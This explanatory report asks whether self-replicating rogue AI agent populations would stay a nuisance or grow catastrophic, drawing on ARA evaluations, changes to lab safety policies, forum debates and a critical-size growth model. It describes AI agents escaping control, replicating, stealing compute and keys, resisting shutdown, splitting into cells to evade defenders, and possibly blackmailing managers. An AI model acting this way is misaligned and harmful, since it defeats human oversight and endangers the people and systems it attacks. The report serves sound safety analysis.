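# Would Rogue AI Populations Stay a Nuisance or Grow into a Catastrophic Threat?

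## What a rogue AI population is and what people disagree about

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run with no human in control, obtain their own computing power and replace the copies they lose. The idea comes from AI safety research. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how much harm it would cause. Some expect something like a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that defenders can't fully eliminate but that doesn't defeat them either. Others expect the population to grow until it threatens governments or very many people, or to make other AI disasters more likely without becoming powerful itself.

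### Models, agents and the hardware they need

These systems run on general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing to programming. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a file that holds billions of numbers in the larger models. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the leading published models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

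To train a model, a developer passes an enormous quantity of text through the network and slightly adjusts its numerical weights after each batch, for weeks or months, on thousands of chips that have to work in step. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights fixed, so the hardware only has to hold them in memory and do the arithmetic for each new fragment of output. Barnett says that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do this arithmetic), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few.

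Smaller models need even less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the research group Palisade, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran one model on a pair of Nvidia H100 chips that rents for $5 to $8 an hour, and smaller ones on a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2. Running one copy around the clock therefore costs between about $9,000 and $70,000 a year. A group of agents that could never pay to train a model might still pay to run one, or steal the computing power. A population needs many copies, though, so the gap between the hardware needed for training and for running is somewhat narrower than it looks from the few chips that one copy uses. Bengio and colleagues also describe how models now do better on hard problems when they use more computing power before answering, so an agent on cheap hardware may perform worse than the same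 model would elsewhere.

Frontier compute is the large clusters that train and run the best models. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. Sub-frontier models are those that lag behind the best. Some of these are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and nobody can recall them afterwards. Other developers keep their best weights private and sell access through an API, an internet connection to the company's own servers. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that if an agent relies on an API, its copy is not independent, because both stop when the developer switches off the server.

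A model by itself only returns text. An agent is a model plus a program, usually called scaffolding, that turns the text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model replies with its next action, such as a computer command. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model sees, and prompts it again, until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck.

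### What counts as a rogue population

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, define a member of the population as an active AI system that can help add other members. Copying a weights file or breaking into a computer does not increase the count until a new agent is running and can help add others. A controller and the subagents it delegates work to count as one member.

A rogue AI population can grow in several ways. Agents can steal API keys, which work like passwords to a company's model servers, and use them to run more agents at the victim's expense. They can break into computers and install an open-weight model, or copy their own weights to outside servers and run them there. They can also recruit agents that are already running. The method matters for containment because a developer can cut off a population that depends on stolen keys, but not one that runs on published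 weights.

Criminals already use AI tools, and a criminal could release agents that copy themselves. Air and colleagues treat such worms (programs that spread from machine to machine) separately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. The distinction matters in practice because a worm's owner wants something from it, may be able to call it off, and can be arrested. If the owner can no longer stop the agents, nobody controls them and they are a rogue population, however they started.

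An ordinary botnet also spreads and replaces its losses, but it takes orders from an operator and its software does only what a programmer wrote. Agents can try a different approach when one fails. However, agents that carry their own model need suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues observe that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have them, so these agents can move into far fewer machines than conventional malware can.

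An agent can also misbehave inside its developer's systems, which safety researchers call a rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards models for solving a problem by whatever means they find. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was mostly a rogue deployment. Agents shared discoveries on a message board inside the company's infrastructure and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka cite the recruitment of agents in that incident as an example of how a population adds members. But OpenAI owned the infrastructure where the agents had gathered and could shut it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the barriers the company has built since, including network perimeters that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. A rogue population, as this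 report uses the term, operates outside such barriers, where no single owner can shut it down.

### From a thought to a test to a policy

Pan and colleagues trace the idea of self-copying machines to the mathematician John von Neumann, who raised it in the late 1940s. It became something to measure in 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organisation now named METR, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things unaided:

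- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy fails and adopt another.

They left escape out of the definition so that the threshold would also be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights.

They then built four simple agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks that they judged easier than real replication. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing a consenting student's university login. The agents completed only the easiest. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name and personalised its email accordingly. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but that the tests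 could not rule it out for the next generation. They argue that replication matters because it makes every other safety estimate harder, since a tester has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time, rather than only what one copy might do.

The two companies whose models they tested both wrote the ability into their safety policies, and both later reduced its role. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that require safeguards before a release, tracked a category named Model Autonomy. Pan and colleagues quote the phrase "self-replication with minimal human instruction" from its critical level. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split that category. Self-improvement remained tracked, while ARA became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without making releases depend on it. Fortune (2025)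 reported that some experts praised the update for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues call the same change a demotion. Both descriptions are partly right, because replication gained its own definition but stopped being a condition for release.

OpenAI's stated reason was that its threat models for ARA were not yet mature enough. Its definition of ARA suggests why. The definition covers agents that survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if they do so without the abilities OpenAI tracks separately, such as hacking and weapons biology. Without those abilities, it is hard to say how a population of agents would cause severe harm.

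A capability similar to ARA still appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The top tier of its loss-of-control scale includes models that can acquire resources and expand their capacity against active countermeasures, though OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory. The main framework may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

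Anthropic went further. Air and colleagues report that its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. Version 2, of October 2024, made replication only one of the reasons for a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test whether a model could do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, partly as an early sign of abilities such as replication. Air and colleagues also report that version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely. Anthropic's (2026) change log runs to version 3.3, of May 2026, and lists no change that would bring replication back.

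None of this reflects a finding that models cannot copy themselves, and their scores on replication tests rose over the same years. The companies have not settled, at least in their published policies, how dangerous this ability is on its own.

### Three outcomes, and what counts as catastrophe

A population grows when it gains members faster than it loses them. In the simplest outcome, it never grows, because agents use up their budgets, stolen passwords expire, and defenders find the machines, until the population dies out. Crawley and Tanaka stress that a population can die out even when its agents succeed in adding new ones, so a single successful copy in a laboratory is only weak evidence that a population would grow.

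In the nuisance outcome, a rogue AI population persists and keeps doing harm, but its size and power stay bounded. For that to happen, some constraint has to get stronger as the population grows. For example, vulnerable machines could become scarce, or larger numbers could attract more attention from defenders. Crawley and Tanaka leave both effects out of their basic model and mention them as natural extensions.

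In the growth outcome, the population's size, wealth or capability keeps rising until the population can threaten states or very many lives. Growth in numbers alone does not guarantee this, because ten times as many agents committing petty fraud no more skillfully than before might just be a larger nuisance.

Catastrophe needs its own threshold, because even a fairly small population could do one terrible thing. OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The lower threshold is too low for this purpose, since ordinary malware has already passed it without any AI (the NotPetya worm did billions of dollars of damage in 2017). In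 this report, catastrophe means harm on the higher scale from one event or one connected campaign. Losses that build up gradually over many years count as a nuisance, however large the total.

### Where the disagreement lies

**Can a population keep growing?** A rogue AI population that grows at first may later stall, because it takes the easiest targets first and defenders learn. METR analyzed the threat of rogue replication in 2024. According to a secondhand summary on Longterm Wiki, its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would reach a dangerous scale, which they put above the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips.

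**Can it catch up with the leading developers?** Kinniment and colleagues list ways in which copies might improve themselves: fine-tuning (further training of finished weights), better scaffolding, and possibly training more advanced successors. The chip counts above would limit the training of successors, and the leading developers would keep improving their own models. A population could also install the next open-weight release. It would then improve at the pace of published models and stay behind the leading developers by however long those releases lag.

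**Can a rogue population do great harm without catching up to frontier models?** It doesn't need a frontier model to use ransomware, blackmail people or pay others to commit crimes, and Kinniment and colleagues worry that large numbers of agents could scale these up massively. They also mention copies that work on specific dangerous skills such as bioweapons design. The answer depends largely on whether mass harm requires rare expertise and materials, or only a lot of ordinary effort.

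**Would it matter mainly through its effect on other dangers?** A population that never threatens anyone directly might still help people who do, or tie up defenders needed in a worse emergency. It might also outlast any later government decision to restrain AI. Barnett counts the release of autonomous models among the steps that are almost impossible to reverse. A visible outbreak could instead reduce those dangers if it served as a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe that leads people to take the larger danger seriously.

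A person can answer no to the first two questions and still be very worried by the last two, which is one reason people who agree about the computing power often disagree about the danger. This report starts with each side's arguments, followed by mathematical models, calculations of computing power, laboratory experiments and the argument that weaker agents could cause mass harm. It then covers incidents on the live internet, the recorded costs of long-lived botnets, and the history of insurgencies and criminal organisations. It ends with scenarios and public reactions, where the evidence is thinnest.

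## The arguments for each view

Most of the arguments on both sides come from two exchanges on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write. The first began in May 2024, when agents built on GPT-4 had completed only the easiest replication tasks. The second began in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The argument for growth

Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, opened the first exchange. Their argument has four steps:

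1. An agent can earn more than its computing power costs, so it can pay for copies.
2. Once such a population exists, nobody can eradicate it.
3. Selection among the copies favours the more capable ones and those that are better at preserving themselves.
4. In the long run, humans lose control.

Suppose a GPU rents for $1 an hour. Segerie and Gédéon expect something like exponential growth if an agent can earn that much every hour without help. An agent that earns exactly $1 can only keep itself running, so it needs a surplus to pay for a copy, though the surplus can be small. If each agent earned $1.10 an hour and spent all of it on renting chips, the population would grow by 10% an hour and double in a little over seven hours. That rate couldn't last long, because it requires the ten-thousandth copy to find paid work as easily as the first and another chip to always be available to rent.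 Segerie and Gédéon also think the population would probably level off, but they don't estimate at what size.

The argument that nobody could eradicate the population is stronger. Copies of the weights would circulate on file-sharing networks, and shutting down the internet to stop them would also stop the deliveries that feed cities. Restarting every cloud provider wouldn't be enough, because individuals could launch the model again and agents could lie dormant on home computers. The population only has to survive in one place to spread again. All of this is plausible for an open-weight model, but survival alone would make the population only a nuisance, so the argument for growth depends on selection.

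Natural selection works only if copies differ and pass their differences on, and two copies of a weights file are identical. Segerie and Gédéon mention that an agent might fine-tune itself slightly to evade defenders who search for the file's digital fingerprint. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie agreed, and expected open-source programmers to drive most of the change because they keep finding ways to shrink models and run them on cheaper hardware. This mechanism is more believable, but it makes the population's progress depend on public software, which defenders can use too.

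It's also unclear where selection would lead, because it favors whatever leaves the most copies now. Segerie and Gédéon cite a computer simulation of evolution in which simulated organisms learned to play dead to avoid elimination. An agent that did the same would be harder to remove but no closer to taking power. One participant in the 2026 exchange argued that a swarm shaped by evolution would follow local incentives and be nearly incapable of long-term scheming, unless a single swarm took over globally. To conclude that selection leads to a takeover, Segerie and Gédéon must also assume that seizing power eventually becomes the best way to spread. They do expect AIs to compete with humans for energy and space, but this competition would matter mainly once the population was already very large.

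They put a 60% probability on an irreversible, gradual loss of control if AI reaches replication "with full adaptation", which includes the ability to hide and to resist shutdown. The estimate therefore covers only the last two steps, assuming the first two have already happened, and they give no calculation for it. They don't expect the first replicating agents to kill everyone, but they describe the next generation as terrifying.

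### Life at the fringes of society

Ngo, by contrast, doubted that rogue agents of roughly human ability would become a catastrophic threat. He argued that they would have to live at the fringes of human society and constantly evade people trying to find them and shut them down. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. Ngo granted that superintelligent systems could do all of this. He worried more about the millions of models that people would deliberately deploy on sensitive work, including AI research, some of which might have harmful goals.

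Ngo assumes that people would hunt rogue agents. Another commenter put the chance of humanity hunting down all autonomous AIs at about 60%, and thought the arguments could not justify more than 70%. The commenter knew of no country that forbids an autonomous AI to exist as long as it obeys other laws. Shutting such agents down would take the cooperation of dozens of governments, or cyberattacks on machines in foreign countries. If the agents behaved like small companies and did no visible harm, the public might not care. This objection is good for quiet agents but weaker for agents that live by theft and fraud, since their victims would complain.

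The hunt for rogue agents might also fail. A third commenter said that agents with money could get hardware by renting it from providers that barely check identity, paying people to buy gaming GPUs in shops, or setting up fake AI startups. Another participant reported renting three machines with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. If the agents then split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, the police could close some without finding the rest. But the commenter did not think that rogue agents would get 5% of the world's GPUs or that these skills alone would let them take over.

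Ngo answered that agents become easier to detect as they do more work, and that payments for computing power are easier to block than crime. If he's right, pressure on the population rises with its size, as the nuisance outcome requires. Splitting into separate cells would weaken that pressure, but cells that avoid contact with each other can't pool their hardware to train a frontier model, which makes it harder for the population to catch up.

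Ngo's premise about the pace of improvement holds only while the leading laboratories keep advancing. Segerie mainly replied that rogue agents might continue to develop during a pause, and Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI could also restrict rogue agents. Ngo compared rogue populations to North Korea's weapons programme during a race between the United States and China to invent something worse than nuclear weapons. The programme could cause trouble, but it would always be the smaller problem and would fall further behind.

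By the end, the two had moved closer. Segerie conceded that phrases in the post such as "without a treaty, we are screwed" went a bit too far, and said he didn't know whether the agents' abilities would plateau. He still expected that people would die and that the agents would be very hard to remove. Ngo didn't dispute that small numbers of agents might survive, but he thought an annoyance that killed some people would be incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI.

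### The argument from scale and better defenders

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built out of AI agents that can work out a different attack for each machine. Older worms such as WannaCry exploited flaws that their makers had chosen beforehand, so patching those flaws could halt them. About two months later, the LessWrong user Derelict (2026) warned in *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* that anyone could give such agents further goals, such as stealing money or attacking hospitals.

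Derelict also offered a better account of where variation could come from. An agent's scaffolding is small and easy to edit. If each agent tried to improve its scaffolding while copying itself, selection would favor the versions that spread fastest, without anyone retraining the model. A commenter compared this to human history, in which culture and technology changed enormously while the brain's basic architecture stayed mostly the same. How far the process could go is unknown. Another commenter thought it depended on how many easy improvements to scaffolding remain, and suggested testing this by breeding scaffolding in a simulated environment.

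A sceptical user replied the next day that near-term rogue agents are very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. One of the user's two main arguments was that economies of scale favour the frontier developers, who already use more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power and might use over half within a few years. Their scale lets them earn more from each dollar they spend on computing. A rogue population with thousands of times less computing power might manage some fine-tuning, but it would be unlikely to catch up.

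The other claim is that defenders have more and better AI. Hardware that can run frontier models is so valuable that its owners watch it closely. If agents openly took over a data centre, the owner would switch it off and reset everything. Agents could instead hide by taking only a small share of its capacity, but then they would give up most of the growth that made them dangerous. Meanwhile, far more frontier agents would be searching for them and repairing the flaws that let them in.

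The sceptic forecast, roughly, that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's AI inference compute at any one time, will not advance the frontier of model capability, and will not increase existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The forecast has no end date and no probability. METR's researchers reportedly considered a population dangerous above 10,000 H100 chips. If the world uses more than a million H100-equivalents for inference, a population could exceed that threshold and still stay within the forecast's 1% limit.

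The sceptic also named two exceptions. The first is that frontier developers might neglect their own security. The sceptic admitted that much of the hardware used for training in early 2026 was set up negligently, which led to the Hugging Face incident. The second is a rule that stops developers from deploying their best models. Defenders would then lose their advantage, and the sceptic thought rogue agents could take over the economy. In the comments, the sceptic set aside a third case, in which a model still in training, better than any other in the world, seizes its developer's computers and then most of the world's AI hardware. The argument therefore covers only rogue agents weaker than those working on defence.

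Some people on the other side accept much of this. A commenter under Derelict's post gave a 20% chance that such worms would appear in the wild by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance by the end of 2027. The commenter expected them to hit the least secure networks, cause major hassle and some financial loss, and pose no existential risk.

### Objections to the nuisance argument

Derelict replied that agents which specialise in spreading don't have to compete with frontier models. They need to be good at breaking in, copying themselves and hiding, much as a virus spreads without any other ability. The sceptic answered that the skill they need depends on the target's defences, and that a system frontier models have repeatedly attacked and repaired should be immune to weaker ones. This is a good answer for systems tested this way. Derelict asked how many have been, and pointed to the Hugging Face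 incident as a sign that companies were letting agents loose without enough supervision instead of using them for defence.

Some people who work in security are pessimistic about organisations' defences. One commenter in the field estimated that at least two in three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a moderately skilled ransomware group. The estimate was based on work with manufacturers, public services and hospitals, and the commenter tried to allow for the fact that customers often call when they are already under attack. Another guessed that a worm using only known attacks could bring down about half of American organisations. Both figures are impressions, but the first commenter's explanation gives a reason to doubt that frontier AI will fix the problem. The commenter said that simple tools already find the worst flaws, but IT departments rarely run them.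 Better AI would find flaws faster, but organisations would still have to install the repairs without breaking the systems they use every day.

The sceptic's answer was that people guard computing power in proportion to its value, so only low-value machines are left unguarded. That is a reasonable argument against growth, because a population can't train anything on such machines, but it's a poor argument against harm. A hospital's old computers are nearly worthless as AI hardware, yet patients may die if they stop working.

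Several people objected that advantages of scale, such as discounts for bulk buyers and long-term contracts, don't matter to agents that steal their computing power, while defenders have to pay for every hour of protection. The sceptic replied that owners who can easily rent out spare capacity notice when it goes missing. Theft also takes work, since agents must find new machines and replace the ones they lose. A thieving population is limited by how quickly it can break into machines and how long it can keep them. Most of the sceptic's argument from scale doesn't apply to such a population, and the conclusion depends on how strong the defence is.

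Rogue agents might also steal the laboratories' progress. A commenter in 2024 pointed out that agents good at hacking would not need to improve themselves if they could steal other people's research. Another noted in 2026 that AI companies had not yet reached level four on the research organisation RAND's scale of security for model weights. The same commenter expected someone to publish an open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos within a year at most. Theft or publication would close much of the gap in ability, at least until the next model came out, but not the gap in hardware. As the sceptic observed, even a freshly escaped frontier model would face millions of others like it, many of them working on security. Still, this objection is stronger than the one about specialists, because the claim that rogue agents will lag behind assumes that the companies can keep their weights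 secure, which few outsiders can check.

### Would competition remove the profits?

Another argument concerns rogue agents that support themselves by working for money. A commenter in 2024 expected human-run businesses to profit from AI agents' work first. A company would sell the agents' services, use the profit to rent more chips, and gradually let the agents launch new copies themselves. Many companies would do the same, until little profit was left for anyone, including rogue agents.

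Lawful businesses keep adding AI agents as long as an agent's hourly income is greater than the hourly price of its chips. Each addition lowers that income or raises the price of chips, until the two are equal. A rogue agent also has to pay for hiding and for replacing lost copies, so at that point it can't cover its costs.

Differences in ability make this worse for rogue agents. One participant in the 2026 debate said that someone with GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, while a business built on it today would quickly lose to rivals with better models. Commenters on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a LessWrong post about self-sustaining agents, also hoped that profit margins would quickly narrow. One suggested that people might build private systems to take the easy money online before rogue agents could.

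The argument is strongest for agents that do legal work on rented chips. An agent on stolen chips doesn't pay *c* and only needs *w* to exceed *h*. Lawful companies don't compete in ransomware or fraud, although human criminals with AI tools do and may take some of the profits. Even in legal markets, developers may charge more than their running costs to recover training costs, so agents with stolen weights, which never paid for training, could undercut them. Competition would probably keep rogue agents out of legal work and push those that survive towards crime.

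The commenter who proposed this argument thought it made the overall picture more alarming. The human-run businesses would create large numbers of self-copying agents with no clear point at which anyone would stop them, and the agents might eventually bribe, persuade or blackmail their managers.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The sceptic treated crime by rogue agents as no different from crime by people with AI, and for both relied on an idea from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano assumes that if an AI with unintended goals finds a plan for gaining influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could follow a matching plan and gain about as much influence. He requires the influence to be flexible, meaning that humans can decide later how to use it, since they don't yet know what they will want.

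If the assumption holds, a small share of resources stays small. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 players, including the AI, should expect to end up with 1% of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. It implies that a rogue population can't increase its share unless it has an advantage that others can't copy. The population's absolute power could still rise as the world economy grows, but so would its opponents' power.

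Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and several of them apply to rogue agents:

- Humans can copy an AI's plan only if they have AI that does what they want. If the models that defend networks share the rogue agents' goals, the defenders' advantage in numbers disappears. The sceptic concedes this but considers it unlikely.
- Humans can die of a plague and software can't. An AI could threaten to release one, and humans would have no equivalent threat.
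- Humans spend most of what they have on living. If they devoted a tenth of their resources to long-term influence and the AI devoted everything, its 1% could become roughly 10%.

Rogue agents can also use illegal strategies that their opponents won't copy. A commenter in 2024 suggested that a full defence might require an AI company to release large numbers of controlled agents that commit crimes, taking the opportunities rogue agents would otherwise use. No lawful organisation is likely to do that.

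Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected more generally that humans make mistakes about their own interests, and that an AI that respects its user's wishes will respect those mistakes, while a rogue AI doesn't have to. Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and thought it unjustified to treat strategy-stealing as the default. Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument. His post concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to work with.

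He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's plan, because it can stop the minority instead. This point matters more for rogue populations than the symmetry argument does. Police can shut down a ransomware business without running one themselves, but they have to find it and want to shut it down.

### Which premises can be checked

Several premises are claims about money, hardware and security that researchers could measure now.

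| Premise | Which view needs it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can earn more than their computing power costs | Growth, if the agents rent their chips | Letting supervised agents do real paid work and comparing income with costs |
| Changes to scaffolding alone make agents much better at spreading | Growth through selection | Breeding scaffolding on a sealed network and watching whether the gains level off |
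| Owners of valuable hardware notice theft quickly | Nuisance | Recording how long intruders keep stolen GPUs and API keys |
| Ordinary organisations repair known flaws before weaker agents find them | Nuisance | Measuring the delay between the publication of a flaw and its repair, especially in hospitals and public services |
| Lawful competition leaves no profit for rogue agents | Nuisance, for agents that do legal work | Tracking the gap between what AI services sell for and what they cost to run |
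| Leading developers can keep their weights secret | Nuisance | Independent attempts to steal them, with the developers' permission |

Other premises are also empirical but much harder to test in advance. Whether governments would hunt agents that seem harmless depends on politics that nobody can simulate. Sealed experiments might show whether selection makes agents better at hiding, but they could not easily show whether selection would lead a large population to seek power over people, because a sealed network contains no society to take over. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns the distant future, so people can look for particular ways it fails but can't confirm it.

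## Mathematical models of when a population grows or dies out

Most of the disagreements so far concern how fast a rogue population adds agents and how fast it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka put these two rates into one equation in October 2026. Their main result is that a population of cooperating agents can have a critical size. The population shrinks below that size and grows above it, even if no single agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

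### Agents that work alone

Suppose a population has N agents, and each one keeps trying to add more, for example by breaking into a computer and installing a model there. The model needs four other quantities:

- τ (tau) is the average time that one attempt takes, which serves as the model's unit of time.
- q is the chance that a lone agent's attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds.
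- μ (mu) is the fraction of its agents that the population loses in one interval of length τ.

In each interval the N agents make N attempts, which add κqN agents on average, while the population loses μN. The rate of change, dN/dt, is therefore given by

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on whether the population grows. The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. If each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval (μ = 0.20), agents have to succeed more than one time in five for the population to grow. Agents that succeed only one time in ten will die out however many there are. A million of them would take only twice as long as a thousand to dwindle to one.

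### Agents that work together

In the cooperative version, all N agents make one joint attempt in each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents, so κ now means the number added per existing member. The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

N no longer drops out, because the chance of success depends on it. Crawley and Tanaka get a formula for p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, only some of which lead to a new working agent. They assume that each extra level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. They also assume that each extra level multiplies the work by the same factor, since every path splits again. Finally, they assume that agents share the search well enough for twice as many agents to do twice as much useful work. Together these assumptions give

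p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group and p_ref is that group's success rate. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra agents help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical population size:

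N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In one example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that 16 agents succeed 10% of the time (p_ref = 0.10), while the population needs a 20% success rate to break even (p_crit = 0.20). With β set at 0.035, each doubling of the group size reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. To break even, the chance of failure has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, a ratio of 1.125. That takes 1.125^(1/0.035), or about 29, times as many agents, which is about 463. The laboratory would see a population that shrinks at every size it tested, and would not learn that 500 agents of the same model could grow.

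Growth starts slowly. With κ = 1, a population of 1,000 agents in this example grows by about 2% per interval, and one of 10,000 by about 8%. At 2%, doubling takes roughly 33 intervals, which is a day and a half if an attempt takes an hour and almost eight months if it takes a week. τ doesn't affect the critical size, but it determines how long defenders have to react.

The equation also describes an average over many possible histories, and with joint attempts those histories can differ a lot. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.20, a population of 463 agents grows to about 830 after a success and shrinks to about 370 after a failure, and four attempts in five fail. The average stays at 463 only because a few lucky populations grow enormously while most shrink. For a typical population to grow under these rules, the chance of success has to be about 27.5%, which requires nearly 7,800 agents according to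 the formula. The gap between these two sizes almost disappears if gains and losses come in small steps, for example with κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02. A population above the critical size can therefore still shrink, and a smaller one might grow through a run of luck.

### How much the critical size can change

Because β is small, the exponent 1/β is large, so small changes in the other inputs greatly change the critical size. Raising p_crit from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, increases the critical size from 463 to about 2,930. The table gives the critical size for other combinations, with N_ref at 16 and p_ref at 0.10. Crawley and Tanaka estimated the table's lowest and highest values of β from tests of hacking ability.

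| Break-even success rate (p_crit) | β = 0.025 | β = 0.035 | β = 0.069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 157 | 82 | 37 |
| 0.20 | 1,780 | 463 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 23,500 | 2,930 | 225 |

The largest figure is more than 600 times the smallest, and present evidence doesn't rule out any of the inputs. This is partly good news for defenders, because if they raised the loss rate from 20% to 25% per interval, a population would need more than six times as many agents before it could grow.

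Better models lower the critical size. If 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size in the main example would fall from 463 to about 90, and at 20% the tested group could sustain itself. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models and keep their deployments below it.

In models with a critical size, a rogue population's survival also depends on how it begins. One escaped agent, or a dozen, would usually die out. A large group that goes rogue together could start above the threshold, and companies already run large groups of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working simultaneously on one mathematical problem, under monitoring and in isolation. Those agents weren't trying to spread, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that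 any existing population is near the threshold.

### Where growth would stop

Above the critical size, a population in the basic model grows forever, because κ and μ stay constant however large it gets.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Keep the values from the main example, set κ = 1, and let the loss rate rise with size:

μ = 0.20 + 0.00001N

Every additional thousand agents now raises the loss rate by one percentage point, perhaps because a larger population leaves more victims and traces. The population grows only if it starts above about 570 agents, and it levels off near 7,400, where it loses about 27% of its agents in each interval and replaces them all. A larger population would shrink back to that level, so this model describes the nuisance outcome.

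If losses rose twice as fast with size, the population could grow only between about 870 and 2,000 agents. If they rose three times as fast, no population would grow. Nobody knows which of these rates of increase is realistic, and the model can't determine it.

The slope also depends on why larger populations lose more agents. If defenders find a group through its internal traffic, the population can split into separate cells. Each cell then faces only the loss rate for its own size, so the ceiling applies to each cell and not to the total. But splitting doesn't help if the losses come from police and companies reacting to the total damage.

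Scarcity can also cap the population. Suppose κ starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero as the population fills 100,000 usable machines. With μ held at 0.20, growth stops at about 36,000 agents. Because few servers have suitable chips, scarcity could limit agents that run on their own copy of the model weights, but less so agents that run on stolen API keys.

The cooperative version also assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, so 10,000 agents gain a hundred times as many new members as 100 agents would. This assumption matters as much as cooperation does. Crawley and Tanaka justify it with the idea of a shared gate that lets every member set up new agents once it is open. A stolen administrator password for a large cloud provider might work that way, but a single hacked server wouldn't, because it can only run so many agents regardless of how many helped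 to break in. If each success brought in 100 agents whatever the population's size, and a fifth of the agents disappeared per interval, the population could never stay above 500 even if every attempt succeeded.

Such a population could divide into teams, each attacking its own target. Total additions would then rise with the number of teams, but the chance of success would depend on team size rather than population size. Once the teams were running, growth would again depend on how capable each team was, as it does for lone agents. The critical size is therefore most plausible where the whole population can use a single discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software.

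Recruitment can also make additions rise with population size. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade in simulated markets, models the spread of a malicious message as R = k·p, where k is the number of agents that read it and p is the chance that a reader obeys it and passes it on. The message spreads when R is above 1. On a forum where every agent reads every message, k is one less than the number of agents, so R rises with each new agent. Even the most resistant model in the study passed the threshold once the forum had more than ten agents. The agents don't need to cooperate for this threshold to apply, and it applies to agents that are already running, such as those on the agents' message board in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

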